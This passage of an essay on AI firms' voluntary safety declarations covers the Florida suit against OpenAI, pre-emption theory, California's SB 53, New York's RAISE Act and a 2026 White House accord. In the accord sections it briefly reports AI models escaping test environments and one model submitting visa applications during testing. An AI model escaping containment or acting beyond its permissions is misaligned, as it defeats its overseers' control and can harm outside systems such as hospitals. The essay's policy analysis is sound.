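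The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and alleges that it was deceptive because the company knew ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information. In a federal securities case, the statement would probably count as puffery. Under Florida's consumer law, however, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. A parent deciding whether a teenager may use a chatbot might take a general assurance of safety more seriously than a professional investor would. OpenAI can answer that a company may care about safety and still make mistakes.

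The state also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety tests, which is easier to check. The state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week, when months were needed, so that it could launch a day before a competing Google product, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint cites the Preparedness Framework, which the state describes as requiring extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors. But OpenAI rated GPT-4o as only "medium", so it could argue that those requirements never applied. Much of the state's account comes from press reports, which it would have to support with documents or witnesses at trial.

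The most precise promise that the complaint says was broken is Altman's alleged pledge of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people. The team allegedly received 1 to 2 percent. A court could check both figures against company records. Yet the Florida Attorney General mentions the pledge in a history of Altman's management and leaves it out of the list of deceptive statements. Breaking a promise, even a precise and important one, does not necessarily mislead customers about a product, and the Attorney General may have left this one off the list because few consumers would have chosen ChatGPT on the strength of it.

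OpenAI tried to have a federal court hear the case because the complaint refers to a federal children's privacy law. The state answered that it was relying only on Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

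On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, to keep minors off the service, and to block the development of new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). If the court granted the part about misrepresentation, it could hold OpenAI in contempt for repeating a prohibited claim.

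Uthmeier also used the company's public statements to argue that it already supported the injunction. His motion describes the injunction as one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed", and adds, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In a video, he invited Altman to join the request if he had "meant what he said about slowing down". This argument works better as publicity than as law, because a company can support rules for a whole industry without agreeing to an order against itself. An OpenAI spokesperson made much the same distinction to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, saying that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation.

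Other plaintiffs have used AI companies' published texts as supporting evidence. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They cited the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, to argue that ChatGPT was badly designed. Two months earlier, Reddit sued Anthropic for taking its users' posts without permission. Reddit contrasted Anthropic's public image as a principled company with its alleged conduct, but relied heavily on Reddit's own user agreement. A published principle can show what a company knew or considered proper, even if proving that the company broke it would not be enough to win.

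### The incentive to stay vague

These cases give lawyers an obvious reason to advise companies drafting principles to leave out anything a court could check. The law firm Dorsey (2019) told clients that the Cigna ruling had "effectively offered companies guidance" on describing their compliance policies, and pointed to the court's approval of statements framed by "caution (rather than confidence)".

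Cigna's reports show how little rewriting this takes. In its report for 2013, the company claimed to have "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". The next year's report left out that claim and said more about how uncertain the regulations were. Cabranes thought that real uncertainty about health care law probably explained the change. That is plausible, but a company with something to hide could make the same edit.

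AI companies have also moved toward looser wording. xAI changed its statement that it would notify the authorities "immediately" to "we may notify", which would make a deception claim harder. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rule about scores with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a highly capable model. The new wording may be better policy because it focuses on whether the safeguards work, but it leaves more room to dispute whether OpenAI has complied. Neither company has attributed its change to the risk of lawsuits, and there are other reasons to want flexibility.

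A signatory takes even less legal risk by saying nothing. While *Kasky* was before the courts, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. For a time, a law that discouraged false statements about factories also kept accurate information about them from the public.

The usual reply is that vague statements earn less trust, so companies that want customers to believe them have to be specific. A hospital buying AI software, for instance, can reject "we value safety" and ask for test results, an audit or a contractual warranty. The puffery defence also supports this reply. To win with this defence, a company has to argue in public that no reasonable investor would have relied on its code of ethics, which is awkward when the code is meant to inspire confidence.

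This works best for buyers with the time and bargaining power to ask questions. A teenager's parents, for example, can't negotiate a warranty with OpenAI. Vague statements may also earn more trust than courts assume. Ratings firms favoured the Business Roundtable's signatories even though the signatories had worse records of violations. A company that makes a vague statement may therefore get some of the reputational benefit of a firm promise with little of the legal risk.

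Vague wording does not protect a company from every claim. Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, such as releasing a dangerous product without adequate testing, and the state could pursue that accusation even if the company had published nothing about safety. The Florida act allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair.

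Legislators can also remove the advantage of vague wording. The EU's new directive on environmental claims bans general terms such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. A company that advertises a future environmental target must publish a detailed plan with measurable deadlines and have an independent expert regularly check its progress. The directive contains no similar rule for a company that calls its AI "responsible".

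## Whether voluntary declarations lead to law or delay it

Legislators who want to regulate AI can borrow definitions and procedures that companies have already accepted in a voluntary declaration. But a declaration can also become a substitute for law, because legislators who would rather not regulate can cite it as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem.

A declaration can serve as a template for a law, making the law easier to write and pass. Companies that already publish safety frameworks lose little when publication becomes compulsory, and they may welcome a law that imposes the same expense on competitors. A declaration can also serve as a substitute for a law. Companies then offer it because it costs them less than the law they would otherwise face, hoping that demand for the law will fade once they have signed.

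In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Mingyan Liu asks whether Executive Order 14409 will lead to binding law or delay it. The order, which President Trump issued in June 2026, invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. It also forbids mandatory licensing, and companies that ignore the invitation face no legal penalty. Liu thinks later statutes can build on such a scheme, but warns that leaving it in place indefinitely could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

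### Buying off the demand for a law

Economists use "pre-emption" to mean companies acting voluntarily to prevent a law. (In American law, it means a federal law overriding state laws.) Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) set out the standard model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Companies first choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether a law is worth the effort of organising. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how strict the law is. Companies can avoid this by cutting pollution just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to organise.

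Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to campaigners but cost them $6 million to win. If companies do nothing, the campaigners organise, win the law and end up $4 million ahead. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth $5 million, a law would add only another $5 million, which is less than the cost of winning it, so the campaigners don't campaign for it. They end up $5 million ahead instead of $4 million, and the companies avoid both a stricter standard and a lobbying battle. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which everyone gains in this way, so a declaration that delays a law is not necessarily bad for the public.

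The good result depends on the protection being real. If companies announce measures worth 5 but deliver 1, campaigners who believe the announcement will give up and get 1 when they could have had 4. Companies might also keep their promise until the campaign has disbanded and then drop it, knowing that a new campaign would cost another 6. Consumers in the model can see what companies have done, but users of an AI system can't see how well its developer guards the weights.

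The model also suggests that companies will offer a weaker declaration when the threat of a law is weaker. If a hostile president raised the cost of winning the law from 6 to 9, companies would have to provide only a little more than 1.

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states around 1990. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if companies were responding to a threat of regulation. The comparison does not show that the cuts prevented any law, and those states may also have had customers who cared more about pollution.

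Online privacy is a better example of delay. In the late 1990s the FTC encouraged American websites to regulate themselves. In May 2000 it reported that, in a random sample of sites that collected personal information, only 20 percent had even partly adopted all four of its basic privacy practices. It voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. The next chairman dropped the request in October 2001, and Congress passed no general consumer privacy law in the following two decades. Self-regulation gave opponents of a law an argument, but the change of administration probably mattered at least as much.

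### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of the technology industry are usually harsher. Thomas Metzinger, who complained about the removal of red lines from the EU's ethics guidelines, described ethics washing as industry's strategy of cultivating ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and delay effective regulation. On his account, companies in the example would announce 5 and deliver 1.

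The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) replied to cruder versions of this charge in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She agrees that companies use the language of ethics to argue for deregulation. But she thinks some of their critics have come to treat ethics itself as public relations and to equate moral philosophy with corporate advisory boards. She also objects to critics who see philosophy as a rival to political organising or as an academic luxury of no practical use. For Bietti, ethics is a way of reasoning about which policies are justified. People need it to judge self-regulation too, because the claim that OpenAI ought to accept a law instead of writing its own rules is an ethical one.

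Bietti's reply defends moral reasoning, but a declaration can be empty even if moral reasoning is valuable. The reply does show that an industry's help in writing an ethical text is not enough to prove that the text is a substitute for law. A critic also has to show that the text made a law less likely or weaker.

### What lawmakers copied

Lawmakers have reused several voluntary texts on AI, sometimes almost word for word.

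| Subject | Voluntary wording | Legal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | OECD, 2019: "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | US National AI Initiative Act: the same words |
| Definition of AI | OECD, 2023: "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers, from the input it receives" | EU AI Act: the same words |
| Model weights | White House commitments, 2023: "safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Executive Order 14110: "measures taken to protect those model weights" |
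| Thresholds | Seoul commitments, 2024: "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable | California's SB 53: "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic risk |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works by consensus, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 with the support of 42 governments. The next year, Congress copied the OECD's definition of an AI system into law. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions", a phrase identical to the OECD's except for a missing comma. But the act mainly organises federal research, so the borrowed definition put no duties on companies.

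The EU took longer to reach the same wording. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI with a list of programming techniques, which would have needed constant updating. OECD governments revised their definition in November 2023, while negotiators in Brussels were finishing the AI Act, and the Act follows the revised version closely. Euractiv reported at the time that the OECD had made the change partly to inform the Act. The influence therefore ran in both directions, and officials often worked on the two texts together.

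A definition is easy to adopt because it settles what a law covers but not what anyone must do. The OECD's principles on fairness and accountability did not pass into law as quickly. A shared value could become law only after somebody had specified what it required. The AI Act treats the values in the EU's ethics guidelines in different ways. Its preamble recalls all seven of the guidelines' principles and calls them non-binding. Legislators turned human oversight and technical robustness into detailed duties for high-risk systems and brought back some of the red lines as prohibitions in Article 5, but they left environmental sustainability and inclusive design largely to further voluntary codes.

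### An order that the voluntary text outlived

In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which the White House described as building on them. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights and what their red-team tests had found, but it did not require them to protect the weights. On watermarking, the commitment with the best record of disclosure, it directed officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Most of the broader aims became instructions to federal agencies.

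Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting but never completed it. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order. Adoption did not last in this case because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress.

### How company frameworks became state law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks. The act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. The required contents were familiar from the earlier frameworks: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, precautions, security for model weights, the use of outside assessors and internal governance. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk,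 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 filled several gaps in the voluntary frameworks. Companies had written of "severe" harm, whereas the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In August 2025, xAI weakened its framework without explanation. Under the law, a developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

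California's act left out the most demanding Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds. Developers don't have to include this promise in their frameworks, but they must keep it if they do. The act may therefore give lawyers another reason to remove strict commitments from frameworks.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and requiring yearly outside audits from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that contained a similar ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious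 incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers could already register.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, preserves more of the Seoul promise. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act's binding duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines.

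Even under the code, a developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that providers increasingly set the standards that others use to measure their systems. If so, companies may have kept much of the freedom they had under the voluntary texts, but a regulator can now punish them for ignoring what they wrote.

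Both states adopted a duty to publish a framework, but neither adopted a ban on releasing certain models. Precision alone does not explain this difference, because the ban is no vaguer than the duty and both depend on contestable judgments about risk. The leading companies already published frameworks, whereas a ban might have stopped a product. The American cases therefore support a modest form of the template theory. Lawmakers made existing practice compulsory, extended it to large developers that had not signed the voluntary texts, and added penalties, but they required little more depth than those texts had.

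### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53. The accord is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

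The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models "should implement" four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer. The original text gave no dates, but the companies added some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

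| Layer | What companies should have | Dates added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; measures to stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
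| Outside auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The verb "should" is weak, but the signatories also committed themselves to the measures, so the obligation is firmer than the Rome Call's "desire to work together". The text sets no penalty for a company that does nothing and gives nobody the power to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves.

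The most specific part of the accord concerns models that break into other people's systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. An outsider who found a company's model inside a hospital's computers would easily recognise the problem. The company could still answer that it had controls but they failed, which is not obviously a breach of the accord.

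The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless. This passage could be the start of a template for a law, since it accepts that one might follow, but it could equally help to postpone legislation because it sets no date.

The participants already disagreed about whether the accord would lead to law or delay it. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility. Vice President JD Vance that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).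 Outside commentators also disagreed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they will have.

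### The bill that failed the same day

Also on 29 September, the Senate blocked a bill that would have made review of AI models mandatory. The bill's failure coincided with a voluntary promise at the White House, which looks like a clear case of pre-emption.

The bill's failure is weaker evidence than it looks that the accord delayed legislation. The administration had ruled out mandatory licensing in its June order, more than three months before the accord, so its opposition to compulsory controls did not depend on the accord. The bill might well have failed anyway. The accord may have made it easier for senators to block the bill, but showing that would take evidence from the senators themselves, such as speeches or messages citing the accord as a reason.

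The model does help explain why the companies conceded so little. Incidents involving escaped AI models had increased public demand for controls, but a federal law still had to get past a hostile White House. With demand high and a law unlikely, companies would have reason to sign something but little reason to accept strict terms.

Secrecy can also prevent legislators from using a voluntary scheme as a model for law. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organisations asked the administration that September to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because members of Congress needed to see it "as they work to codify guardrails". Trump did publish the accord, on his own social network, so legislators can copy its terms.

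### From an accord without dates to five deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force took its first "action" because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. By mid-October the force had adopted a charter (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days in that title would end in mid-February 2027.

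The force met the six companies in early December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, and they make the commitments more precise. On 1 January a journalist will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a false answer to customers or investors could be deceptive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the force and would be well placed to notice a false answer.

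But hiring an auditor does not guarantee that a company will learn anything, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also write the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets a standard that is too low. When chemical manufacturers hired outside auditors on similar terms, researchers detected no further fall in pollution or accidents. The accord is somewhat better in one respect, because its auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work, not only whether the company has a system for managing them. None of the December commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

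Five of the six signatories had already promised the White House in 2023 that outside experts would test their models. The promise to hire an auditor, made three years later, is firmer and easier to check, but it is still voluntary, which is roughly the pattern Liu warned about.

### Evidence that would separate the two theories

The timing of declarations cannot show whether they lead to law or delay it. A company expecting a law might sign a declaration to shape the law or to stop it, so both theories predict a rush of signatures when legislators start to take an interest. Companies also improve their texts as legal deadlines approach, as several did in 2026, but this does little to settle the question.

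Signatories' responses to proposed laws on the same subject are more informative. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have let a voluntary signature stand in for a state duty, although the EU code has a law behind it. The following month, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Both companies had made the same promises in Seoul but used them differently. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. The donation was personal, but it is a reason to doubt that everyone who signed the accord wants it to become law.

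Comparing jurisdictions gives better evidence. The largest developers made the same promises in Seoul regardless of where they sold their products. The EU and two large US states went on to pass binding rules, while Congress did not, so the declaration alone cannot explain either result. When a majority wanted a law, it could draw on the voluntary texts for wording and for a level of protection that companies found hard to call impossible. Opponents could cite the same texts against legislation where no such majority existed.

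The cases of adoption also make declarations seem to lead to law more often than they do, because anyone who starts from a successful law and looks for precursors will find some. A fairer test would start with the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed in 2019 and count how many left recognisable wording in a statute. The count would probably be low, and it would still miss the laws that nobody proposed because a declaration had made them seem unnecessary. Laws that were never proposed leave few records, so the evidence for delay will tend to look weaker than the evidence for adoption even if delay is just as common.

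The accord is a good opportunity to collect such records because its outcome is not yet known. Researchers could note now which companies support a federal audit requirement, and check in a year whether their lobbyists have cited the accord for or against one. They could also check whether companies keep their auditors if the incidents stop and Congress loses interest, since a company that had hired them only to avoid a law would then have little reason to renew the contract.
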